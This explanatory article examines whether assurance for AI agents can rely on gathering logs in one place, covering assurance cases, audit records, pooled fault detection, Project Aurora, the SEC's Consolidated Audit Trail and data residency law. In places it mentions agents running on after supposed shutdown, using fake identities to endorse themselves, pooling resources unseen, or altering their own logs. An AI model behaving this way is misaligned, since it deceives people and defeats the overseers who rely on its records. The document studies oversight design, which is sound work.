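# Central and distributed oversight of AI: whether assurance can rely on gathering logs in one place

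## What assurance, logs and central aggregation mean

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system meets stated requirements in actual use. Engineers developed the idea for aircraft controls, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices, and have since applied it to artificial intelligence. The US standards agency NIST defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and adds that people typically obtain it relative to a set of specific claims. One can therefore assure only that an AI system does, or never does, a particular thing in a particular setting.

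Much of the evidence about a system in use comes from its logs, which are records the system automatically makes of events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. Central aggregation means bringing logs from many systems or organisations into one store that one body can search. It is hard to say whether assurance can rely on central aggregation in high-consequence settings, where one failure can cause death, large-scale loss or irreversible harm, because law and secrecy often keep records in those settings apart.

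Suppose nine organisations in four countries, two of them in the European Union, use the same AI agent, a language model that can carry out tasks by calling software tools. Three are hospitals, where the agent prepares medication orders, and three are banks, where it reviews loan files. A payment processor uses it to hold or release suspicious transfers, an electricity grid operator to schedule repairs, and a defence ministry to sort requests for supplies. The company that makes the model is the developer, the nine organisations are the operators, and any body that checks their use of the agent is an overseer. There will be several overseers, since a bank supervisor does not inspect hospitals.

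The nine are invented, but such uses exist. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial system in which an agent replaced a rules engine. Customers' data then passed through a document store and a model endpoint that the old system didn't have. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems.

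### Assurance cases, and why a dashboard is not enough

An assurance case is the usual way to set out assurance. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that connects them. Under NIST's *assurance case* entry, the underlying assumptions should also be explicit. The definition in the international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), has the same three elements.

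One of the hospitals might claim that no medication order from the agent reaches a patient until a pharmacist has approved it. As evidence, it could offer test runs, an inspection of the software that blocks unapproved orders, and six months of logs in which every order has an approval. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim: the blocking software is on the only path to the pharmacy system, the tests included a network failure, and a bypass would have left a trace in the logs. One assumption is that pharmacists read the orders they approve.

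The argument is easy to leave out because logs look so much like proof. But if the agent had a second, unlogged route to the pharmacy system, six months of clean logs would be very weak evidence. This gap is the principal concern of *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which says that claims and evidence without a sound connecting argument "create the appearance of assurance". Logs are also only one sort of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists operational data as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as formal methods, expert judgement and mechanistic evidence.

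Most teams that run machine-learning systems already have automated tests, alerts when performance drifts and a way to roll back a bad release. That may well be enough for a film recommender, but the ship-classification society DNV argues that it falls short in high-consequence domains. DNV's *AssuranceOps* gives the example of a vision model that helps an autonomous ship spot obstacles. The team can monitor the model continuously and still not know whether the ship can navigate safely in fog, which is what the ship's owner and regulator care about. Safe navigation depends on the sensors, the navigation system and the crew as well as the model, and somebody has to work out beforehand what each of them must do when visibility drops.

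There is also a statistical reason. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the standard for commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failing. To get even those odds for a billion hours, engineers would have to observe a billion hours of operation, or around 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, this would still take more than a century.

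Pooling records from many operators can shorten the wait. If each of the nine operators ran 1,000 copies of the agent around the clock, together they would collect a billion hours in just under 13 years, and the developer would have to leave the model unchanged throughout. With a laxer target of one serious failure in 100,000 hours, the same 9,000 copies would collect enough hours within the first day. Observation alone therefore cannot realistically show that a model meets the strictest targets, but it can provide much of the evidence for a modest one, provided that every failure is visible in the logs and that an hour at a bank counts as evidence about a hospital.

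Aircraft makers avoid this problem by combining observation with evidence from the system's design and verification. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if this evidence makes engineers 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous fault, then *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. A first year of service that needs 100,000 failure-free hours would then take only 10,000 hours of testing, and experience from that year helps to justify the next. But the initial confidence comes from understanding why the system works, and engineers can understand little of why a trained neural network works. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think the tenfold extrapolation may not apply to systems with AI components.

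AI agents strain the assurance case in another way. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), the traditional case assumes that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes, and autonomous AI systems challenge all three assumptions. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard also excludes the assurance of a service in ongoing operation from its scope. An agent that one developer keeps updating for nine customers closely resembles such a service.

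### Logs and audit records, monitoring and audit

NIST defines a log as a record of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. A typical entry at the hospital might show that at 14:02 the agent called the pharmacy tool and the call succeeded. That may be enough for a programmer looking for a bug, but someone investigating a patient's death also needs to know who asked for the order, on whose authority the agent acted, which patient's data it read, which rule allowed the order, and whether anyone has changed the entry since.

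An audit record is structured and protected so that an outsider can use it to answer such questions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes audit records from logs. A programmer decides what goes into a log, often in free text, and nothing guarantees that the log is complete. An audit record follows a fixed format, covers every decision, makes later tampering detectable, and can be understood by a reader who has only some of the other records. On this view, a company does not produce audit records by labeling part of its log stream "compliance".

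What a record contains matters as much as its format. Under a general NIST security requirement, given on CSF Tools' *03.03.02* page, a record must include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. That requirement was designed for ordinary computer systems, and it can leave out the most important fact about an agent, which is who gave it permission. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reviews compliance guidance that adds the human authoriser, the data the agent accessed and their sensitivity, and the result of the policy check. The guidance also calls for the system to write the record as the event happens, since a record pieced together at the end of a task is partly guesswork. Tallam would go further and store the whole chain of delegation, for instance from a doctor to a planning agent to a second agent that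 places the order.

MITRE's *Terminology*, a vocabulary for computer events, treats "audit record" and "log entry" as synonyms, but the difference still matters in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby list logging among the functions that may be critical to a system, and cite how hard it was to show conclusively that the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system had failed. Faulty data from Horizon had helped to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters.

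Records can be used for monitoring, which is watching events as they happen, or for audit, which is judging them afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, uses "monitoring" more broadly to cover any kind of measurement after release, from security checks to studies of how people work with the system. The narrower sense is more useful here because monitoring and audit need different things from a central store. Monitoring needs speed and somebody who can step in before the harm is done. An auditor can take months, but needs complete, unaltered records and must be able to understand them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened, and that further review can catch a careless reader's mistakes but cannot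 make up for a lack of understanding.

### Three questions inside the word "central"

People who call for central oversight of AI may mean centralising custody, query or authority. Custody is physical and legal possession of the records. Query is permission to search the records or use them to answer questions. Authority is the recognised power to permit, restrict or stop what the system does. One body can have all three, and a national regulator with its own data centre and the power to revoke licences would come close, but they can easily be divided among several bodies.

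A party can have custody of logs without being able to query them. For example, one of the hospitals might pay a storage company to keep an encrypted copy of its logs but not give the company the key. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for the EU AI Act and its logging duties, with separate questions about how an organisation will store its logs and who may read, query or export them.

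Someone can have access to information without the power to act on it directly. The standard example is a company's board of directors, which can request reports on almost anything in the business but does not run the production line. Manheim and Homewood borrow their terms from research on such boards. In that research, control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the same separation to a software design, in which components pass data and reviewed recommendations to each other without conferring authority.

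Authority can also be central while the records are scattered. In Tallam's architecture, a single component decides on every action an agent proposes, and the network, identity, device and data controls enforce its decisions. Tallam expects the records of a long task to end up in several systems, sometimes in several organisations, and designs them so that an auditor who has only some of the records can still narrow down what the agent might have done.

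For the nine operators, "central oversight" could mean that all their logs sit on one server, that each operator keeps its own logs and an inspector may search them, or that one office can switch the agent off everywhere. The operators would resist some of these more than others. The defence ministry might well obey an outside instruction to stop using a faulty version of the agent but refuse to hand over any of its logs.

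### The argument for relying on a central store

Applied to the nine operators, the argument runs as follows.

1. What matters is recorded: the operators' logs capture the events that bear on whether the agent behaved acceptably.
2. The records may be brought together: law, contracts and secrecy rules allow the operators to send them to one store.
3. The gathered record is enough to support a finding about the agent's behaviour.
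4. The central store does not add more risk than it removes.
5. The centre can act in time to prevent or limit harm.
6. No distributed design does as well.

Therefore, assurance for the agent can and should rely on gathering logs in one place.

Premise 1 covers both the agent's outputs and the context of each event, such as text a user pasted in beforehand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that operators may be unable to monitor some of that context.

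Premise 2 has to hold despite three kinds of barrier. Data residency is a legal or contractual requirement to keep or process data in a given territory. Classification is a state's system of secrecy levels, which determines who may see information and on which networks it may be kept. Regulatory separation is the division of oversight among bodies whose mandates and secrecy duties limit what they may share with one another.

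Premise 3 is separate because an overseer could collect every log lawfully and still be unable to conclude anything from them. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark, scores whether records of agents' decisions are sufficient to answer a given governance question. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) treats each piece of evidence as applying only to one deployment. If that is right, a store with nine operators' logs contains nine separate bodies of evidence, and the calculation about pooled hours can't be used without a further argument.

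Premise 4 is mostly about custody, since whoever holds all the records can also lose them all. Premise 5 is about authority. A centre that detects a fault within seconds does not satisfy premise 5 if only the hospital can stop the agent and nobody there can be reached.

Premise 6 compares the central store with the alternatives, which leave records where they are. In a federated query, an overseer sends a question to many record holders, and each computes its answer locally and returns only the result. Operators can also keep tamper-evident logs, which let an outsider detect later changes or deletions. Or they can issue attestations, which are signed, checkable statements about a system or event that others can use without seeing the underlying data.

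If any of the first five premises is false, a central store cannot do what the conclusion requires. If only premise 6 is false, the store would work, but the operators would not need to build it. The premises may also hold for some operators and not for others. The three banks might satisfy every premise among themselves, but the argument could still fail if the defence ministry joined.

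## The case for gathering records in one place

Supporters of a central store can make four points. Some harms show up only when somebody compares records from several sites. Investigators cannot reconstruct an incident from records that cannot be linked to each other. A single reporting standard makes findings from different operators comparable. An operator will also find it harder to alter a record that someone else holds. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where regulators have collected records across firms for decades.

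### Faults too small for one operator to notice

Suppose each of the nine operators expects its agent to set off 100 alarms in a normal week, with a standard deviation of 10. The developer then ships a faulty update that adds ten alarms a week for each operator. Each now sees about 110 alarms, one standard deviation above normal. Chance alone produces a count at least that high about one week in six, so no operator has much reason to investigate.

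Suppose the nine counts are added together. The normal total is 900, and the fault adds 90. Random variation grows more slowly than the total, because a quiet week at a bank partly offsets a busy one at a hospital. If the nine counts vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 9 × 100 = 900, so the standard deviation of the total is √900 = 30. The excess of 90 is therefore three standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a total that high about once in 14 years.

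With *n* operators, the excess grows in proportion to *n* and the random variation in proportion to √*n*, so the fault stands out √*n* times more clearly. A single operator can get the same clarity by waiting nine weeks, when its own excess is also 90 against a random variation of 30. But by then all nine operators have had the fault for nine weeks, and it has set off 810 extra alarms instead of 90. Pooling reveals the fault eight weeks sooner, which matters a good deal if the alarms concern medication orders.

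This result depends heavily on the assumption that the operators' counts are independent. Nine copies of one agent may well have busy weeks at the same time, for example whenever the developer's servers are slow. If any two operators' counts have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the total rises from 30 to 52, and the excess falls to 1.7 standard deviations. That is still more than one standard deviation, but it would no longer be conclusive.

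Adding up the counts can also hide a fault. If one hospital had thirty extra alarms and there were none elsewhere, the excess would be three standard deviations at that hospital but only one in the total, so an overseer needs the count for each site as well as the sum. The operators could provide this by sending in nine weekly totals, without gathering their logs in one place.

### Harms made of links between sites

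Counting faults across sites works when the same fault repeats everywhere, but it doesn't reveal harms that consist of connections between sites. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, examine this problem for the Australian government in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They sort deployments of AI agents by how much governance the interacting agents share.

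An organisation that runs all the agents itself can inspect every one. When several organisations put agents on a shared platform, the platform's operator sits between them and can map which agents influence which. The open internet has no such operator. This leaves a population-scale monitoring gap, in which nobody can see the whole population of agents and nobody is responsible for maintaining the monitoring.

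Several things could go unseen in that gap. A group of agents might gradually accumulate money, computing power or reputation, or jointly acquire a capability that none of them has alone. Copies of an agent might keep running after its owner thinks they have shut down. Fake identities are the easiest case to picture. One agent registers under many names and uses each to endorse the others, so every newcomer who checks finds a popular, well-reviewed trading partner. Only someone who can trace the endorsements back to their owner will detect the deception. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

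They think monitoring shared among volunteers, statistical detection from partial views, and combining results across deployments could work, though they consider all three to be at an early stage. They do not call for a central store. They do argue for starting soon, because population-scale monitoring is easier to assemble while the ecosystem is still forming and may be impossible to add later. The nine operators are better placed than agents that meet strangers online, since the operators know one another's identities and could appoint a body to watch the whole group. A central store would be one way to give that body its view.

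### Project Aurora: pooled and separate monitoring compared

Money laundering is also a harm that arises from linked transactions. Launderers pass money through accounts at several banks, often in several countries, and each transfer can look ordinary to the bank that handles it. In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, measured how much a wider view of payments would help detect laundering.

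The team simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. It tuned the simulation to patterns in real payments, then added two kinds of money laundering. In complex layering, money spreads from one account through several layers of other accounts and converges on a final one. In smurfing, launderers split cash into deposits below a reporting threshold, then move it on.

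The team first compared how many launderers could be found with different levels of access to the same payments. Institutions that worked alone and used fixed rules, as many do today, found at most 25% of the launderers. Those that worked alone but used machine-learning models found more than twice as many. The best model was a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of links between accounts. It found about 80% when given the payments of all six countries at once.

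Banks could rarely pool raw payment data like this, so the team then tested four arrangements that protect the data. In the pooled arrangements, institutions encrypted the details that identify people and added random noise to the rest before sharing the data. The team had hoped to encrypt everything, but the encrypted data was too large to process. In the decentralised arrangement, institutions used federated learning, in which each one trains a shared model on its own payments and passes on only the changes to the model. The hybrid arrangement pooled data within each country and used federated learning between countries. The table gives approximate results from BIS, with siloed rules as the baseline for false alarms.

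| Arrangement | Where the payment data go | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siloed rules | Nowhere | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| National pools | One pool per country | 60% | Close to the cross-border figure |
| Decentralised | Nowhere | Slightly under 70% | 40% |
| Hybrid | One pool per country | 70% | Over 75% |
| Cross-border pool | One pool for all six countries | 75% | 80% |

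BIS reports that the cross-border pool finds three times as many launderers as current practice, but this compares machine learning on pooled data with rules applied within each institution. Replacing those rules with machine learning, without pooling any data, raises detection from 25% to more than 50%, so pooling accounts for only the rest of the gain. The percentages are also rough. In its summary, BIS says the hybrid finds "almost twice as many" launderers as siloed rules, which is hard to reconcile with detection rates of 70% and 25%.

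The decentralised arrangement found more launderers than the national pools did, and no payment data left any institution. However, it cut false alarms by 40%, which was no better than machine learning achieved inside single institutions. It could also miss the links between the launderers it caught, while the cross-border pool uncovered much more of the network across countries. The decentralised version may be enough for a bank that wants to freeze a suspicious account, but a prosecutor who wants to know where the money went needs those links.

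Performance on real payments is much harder to predict. The models looked for patterns that the project team had planted, and the best of them trained on data in which every launderer was correctly labelled, whereas real banks never find out about most of the laundering they miss. The simulated records had no missing fields and used the same format in all six countries. The team also assumed that laundering patterns stay stable, but real criminals would presumably adapt to a new monitoring system. Project Aurora is therefore good evidence that linked payments contain information that separate ones lack, but not that a real pool would catch three-quarters of launderers, or that six countries would agree to build one. BIS wants long pilots on real data, alongside existing systems, and is exploring implementation in *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

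A later experiment had less favourable results for central monitoring. For BIS's *Project Hertha*, the Innovation Hub and the Bank of England simulated 308 million transactions over a year among 1.8 million accounts at eight banks in one country. The payment system's operator, which could see every bank's transactions, found 39% of the illicit accounts, while the banks, working separately, found 44%. The operator had only a minimal set of facts about each transaction, while the banks had other information about their own customers.

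The combination worked better than either alone. Guided by the operator's findings, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts than before, which would raise the share of illicit accounts they found from 44% to about 49%. For laundering patterns that were not in the models' training data, the improvement was 26%. In this experiment, the operator's wider view was most useful as a supplement to local knowledge. An AI overseer with a record of every event at nine sites, but little detail about each, might likewise miss things that are obvious to a hospital's own pharmacists.

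### Incidents that cross organisations

Records from several sites also matter after something has gone wrong. Suppose the payment processor's agent holds a hospital's payment to a drug supplier. The supplier stops delivering, the hospital's agent substitutes another drug, and a patient reacts badly to it. The processor's log identifies the payment by a transaction number, and the hospital's log identifies the order by a purchase number. Even if both logs are accurate, unless they share an identifier, an investigator has to match the records by amount and time, and more than one payment may fit.

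The same thing can happen inside a chain of agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a hypothetical workflow in which one agent triggers another and the two together call eleven tools. The first agent's approval screen shows three tools and the second agent's shows four. Someone who reads both screens sees at most seven, and could approve the work without knowing about the other four. The paper describes a similar gap in the trace viewers that people use to check on agents, where each agent's expanded view shows only some of the tools.

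This scenario is hypothetical. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to draft about 1,700 possible threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems, then had an expert review them. The scenario makes the problem easy to understand but is not evidence of how common it is.

A broader survey suggests that good records of this sort are rare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It found few documented deployments that reliably let people do three things from end to end: trace every consequential action to a human, confine it to what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. One difficulty is that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that carries out the request may belong to different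 parties, so each may have a different piece of the record.

Putting records in one store does not link them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, spent years trying to merge records from separate markets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this as "a cumbersome, complex, and time-consuming process that was prone to error". Regulators first had to translate the records into one format and then find fields that the sources had in common. If there were none, or the shared fields were too coarse, they might have to match records by hand or fail to match them. The hospital and the processor would have the same trouble if they sent their logs to one server. To avoid it, they would first need to agree on a shared identifier and attach it to each order and payment from the start.

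### One standard, and a copy out of the operator's reach

The calculation with nine operators assumed that an alarm means the same thing at every operator. Suppose one bank's software logs an alarm for each blocked tool call, and another's logs one for each blocked task. A task with five blocked calls then produces five alarms at the first bank and one at the second. The first bank will look far worse, and a regulator who ranks the two by number of alarms may visit the wrong one.

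A central store helps to enforce a common standard for logs, though operators could adopt one and still keep their own logs. A body that receives records every day can notice on the first day that a field is missing, and refuse the file. If the records stay on the operator's machines, the gap may go unnoticed until an investigator needs that field. BIS lists inconsistent data among the technical challenges that a real version of Project Aurora would face.

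However, a shared form that suits hospitals, banks and a grid operator equally well may record only what they have in common. Each would still need its own fields for what matters most locally, such as the maximum dose of a drug or the state of a power line.

An operator whose agent has harmed someone has a motive to alter the logs, and its staff usually have the access to do so. The agent may also be able to change its log if it has broad permissions on the machine that stores it. If an outside body receives a copy of each event as it happens, later edits to the operator's log achieve little because it will no longer match the copy.

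How well an outside copy protects records depends largely on how soon it is made. If the operator uploads logs at midnight, it can edit the day's entries until then. The copy will also lack any events that the agent never logged or that the operator filtered out before sending. Everyone must trust the body that holds the copies, although it would usually have less to gain than the operator from changing them. That body does not need full copies, because a short digital fingerprint of each record is enough to reveal a later change.

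### The Consolidated Audit Trail: a central log in practice

The United States has already built a very large central log, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers orders for shares and options across American markets. For decades before it, regulators requested trading records from brokers on paper forms known as "blue sheets", which became electronic in the late 1980s. The blue sheets cover only completed trades. Later systems also recorded orders, but each covered only part of the market. One began with Nasdaq shares after a 1996 settlement, and another covered options after a settlement in 2000.

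Some kinds of manipulation are hard to see in completed trades. In spoofing, a trader places orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can fill them. To catch a spoofer active on several exchanges, a regulator needs the cancelled orders from all of them. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to design a single audit trail. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024.

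The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) uses identifiers to join records from different firms. Every firm that handles an order reports what it did and attaches an identifier to each event. The central repository links these events into a chain and gives the chain a single number. A regulator can then follow an order from the customer's broker through every exchange that handled it until it was filled, changed or cancelled. According to the SEC, no other source gives regulators order-level information across markets.

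Conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because a single regulator had legal power over every firm that had to report, all the firms were in one industry, and an order to buy shares goes through a few standard steps. The nine AI operators as a group have none of these advantages, and an agent's work is much harder to reduce to standard steps. Even for share trading, the benefits are not certain. In April 2026 the SEC opened a comprehensive review of the system and asked for comments, partly to examine how effective it was and how regulators used it.

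In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After several rounds of savings, the 2026 budget was about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate. The SEC approved further cuts in March 2026 (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment*, 2026).

A large part of the overrun came from the amount of data. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events. Its operators had little control over this, because traders and their software decide how many orders and quotes to send. Anyone planning a central store for AI logs would face a similar problem, since one request to an agent can set off any number of tool calls.

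Privacy was the other main complaint. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the head of the American Securities Association called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The association, which led the industry's opposition to the CAT's data collection, feared warrantless government surveillance and foreign hackers.

The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the customer details they had already collected. The CAT now gives each customer a code. Regulators can follow the code across brokers and markets, but they have to ask a broker to learn whose it is.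 The most sensitive information in the system, customers' identities, is therefore back with the firms, and regulators can still use the central log for much of its original purpose.

Opponents have also gone to court. A class action in Texas contests the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. The trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group sued over who should pay for it. In July 2025 a federal court struck down the funding plan but put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). By March 2026 another suit over funding had reached the appeals court.

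Many of the critics wanted the store to have a different owner more than they wanted it closed. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main lobby group, blamed the exchanges' management for insular decisions and cost overruns. The SEC's chairman took a similar view in an August 2026 letter, writing that investors and market participants wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding the system (Atkins 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). He thought a transition would probably last until late 2027.

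On 20 November 2026 the SEC formally proposed to rescind Rule 613. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or a body it chooses, and Congress would fund the system. The proposal was still open for comment in early December. If the SEC adopts it, one federal agency will control a log that a consortium of exchanges now runs. The American Securities Association, which had called the CAT a honeypot, has welcomed the plan.

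## Data residency and records that may not leave a country

The Consolidated Audit Trail gathers American trading records under American law, so its designers could largely ignore borders. The nine AI operators work in four countries, and a single store would be abroad for at least three of them. Suppose the two countries outside the European Union are India, where the payment processor is based, and the United States. The argument for a central store depends on all four countries letting the logs leave.

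A company can sometimes satisfy a data residency requirement by keeping one copy in the country and sending another abroad. Strict data localisation bans the second copy. Sovereignty concerns whose courts and officials can compel disclosure, which does not always depend on where the data are stored. If a German hospital rents storage in Frankfurt from an American cloud company, its data reside in Germany. But under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data controlled by a provider under US jurisdiction, wherever the provider stores them.

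*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) calls this aspect legal sovereignty and distinguishes it from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system and act on what one sees. A country could have full jurisdiction over a log and still depend on a foreign company to run it.

### Why privacy law covers an AI agent's log

A traditional server log might contain little more than a time and an error code. A useful log of an AI agent also contains the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved and its answer. When a bank's agent reviews a loan file, the log can become a second copy of the customer's file, because the prompt may name the applicant, the documents may include payslips, and the answer may give a reason for refusing the loan.

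Giving someone abroad remote access to that copy can also count as exporting it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, treats remote access from outside the EU as a transfer if it makes personal data available to a separate organisation. Under its 2023 guidelines, an employee who opens the company's own files on a business trip is not making a transfer, because no separate organisation receives them. An overseer outside the EU is a separate organisation, so a hospital that kept its logs in Germany and gave the overseer a login would still have to follow the transfer rules.

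### What four sets of rules do to a central log

Chapter V of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets conditions for sending personal data to a central log outside the EU. It does not restrict transfers within the EU, so operators in two member states could share a store in either one, although they would still need a lawful reason to share health or loan records. Sending data outside the EU is simplest when the European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. Without such a decision, the operator can sign standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Chapter V also allows exceptions for particular situations, such as a legal claim, but a daily feed of logs would be hard to fit into them.

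Courts can strike down these routes, as the EU's Court of Justice did with the Commission's arrangements for the United States in 2015 and with their replacement in 2020. Since the second ruling, an operator that relies on contractual clauses has had to check whether the destination country's law would stop those clauses from protecting the data. Encryption can help if the logs are only stored abroad, but it helps much less if an overseer has to search them there, because somebody abroad then needs the key.

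In China, the rules depend partly on who receives the data. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban for personal information. Suppose the developer signs up a tenth operator, a bank in Shanghai. The bank may be able to send some logs to the developer under separate rules for commercial exports. But if the overseer is a foreign agency with enforcement powers, the bank would probably need official approval before adding its logs to a central log held by that agency.

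India comes closest to an outright ban on records leaving the country, though only for payments. The Reserve Bank of India's 2018 circular *Storage of Payment System Data* requires payment companies to store all their payment data in India. The central bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, including data held by the companies' vendors. In later answers to companies' questions, it said the requirement covers customers' names and account details, as well as transaction references, timestamps and amounts. An AI agent that holds or releases suspicious transfers would have all of these in its log.

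The exceptions are narrow. A company may process payments abroad, but it must bring the data back and delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. For cross-border payments, it may also keep a copy of the domestic part abroad. The company may share data with an overseas regulator if the Reserve Bank approves, depending on the nature and origin of the transaction.

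It is unclear whether monitoring an AI agent would count as processing a payment. If it did, a foreign centre could monitor the processor's agent as it worked, but would no longer have the records to audit a month later.

Tampi (2026) writes in *Data localisation is not a binary question* that Indian companies outside finance can generally host ordinary personal and business data overseas, subject to sector rules and any restrictions the government announces. An Indian hospital might therefore be able to export its logs from an agent even though the payment processor must keep its logs from the same agent in India.

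The American rule usually makes a central log harder to run but does not forbid it. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes the programme, which began in April 2025, as "effectively export controls" on Americans' bulk sensitive data. White & Case (2026), a law firm, reports that every part has been in effect since October 2025. The rule targets access by six "countries of concern", which CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, and by people and companies tied to them. It prohibits some transactions, such as selling bulk data to any of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization to conduct restricted transactions*, an American company may still hire those people and companies as employees or vendors if it meets security requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations also exempts data transactions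 that are an ordinary part of financial services.

An American hospital could therefore generally send its logs to a store in Germany or India, but it would need to know who can read them there. Access by a database administrator in Shanghai could be enough to make the rule apply. Companies that rely on the security requirements also face audit and certification duties (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*).

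Pooling logs can trigger the American rule, which applies to health data only when a collection covers more than 10,000 Americans. Suppose three American hospitals each have logs on 4,000 different patients, too few for the rule to apply. An American company that ran one store for all three would hold records on 12,000 patients, and could not give the administrator in Shanghai access to them without meeting the security requirements.

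### Does residency defeat aggregation?

The argument that data residency laws rule out gathering AI logs in one place has three premises: the logs contain protected data, the law requires protected data to stay in its home country, and a store that serves several countries must be outside most of them. If all three hold, no central store could lawfully hold all the logs.

Most of these laws do not require protected data to stay in the country, which weakens the legal case against a central store. Europe lets data leave under conditions, the United States mainly restricts who may have access, and China's ban on disclosure to foreign authorities depends on the recipient. Only the Indian rule comes close to requiring data to stay in the country. One country with such a rule would not rule out a central store, because the operators could build it there. European banks could send their logs to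 Mumbai under contractual clauses, if they were satisfied that Indian law would not undermine those clauses, and India is not a country of concern under the American rule. It would take two countries with strict localisation to rule out a single store, and then only for the kinds of data that both of them keep at home.

A log store in Mumbai would suit the Reserve Bank of India best, because a European overseer would still need the Reserve Bank's approval to get the payment processor's records. India's rule was meant to help its own supervisor see everything, so it is a fairly good argument for central stores if each country has its own.

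Lawful transfers are therefore good evidence that logs can be gathered in one place, but assurance might still depend on permissions that a court or a foreign agency can withdraw. If the European banks lost their legal basis for sending logs, the overseer would stop receiving them even though nothing about the agent had changed.

### Pseudonymised logs after *EDPS v SRB*

Operators could instead pseudonymise the records before sending them, replacing names and account numbers with codes and keeping the key that links the codes to people. If a coded log is not personal data for the overseer who receives it, the GDPR's transfer rules might not apply.

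The leading case arose from the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on possible compensation. It gave some of these comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in EU institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

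In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. It held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people who wrote the comments, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB could identify them, and its duty to tell them who would receive their data arose when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them.

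In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, Chiara (2025) reads the judgment as supporting a relative approach, under which the same file can be personal data for one party and not for another. The SRB falls under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation's definitions match the GDPR's, so the reasoning should also apply to hospitals and banks.

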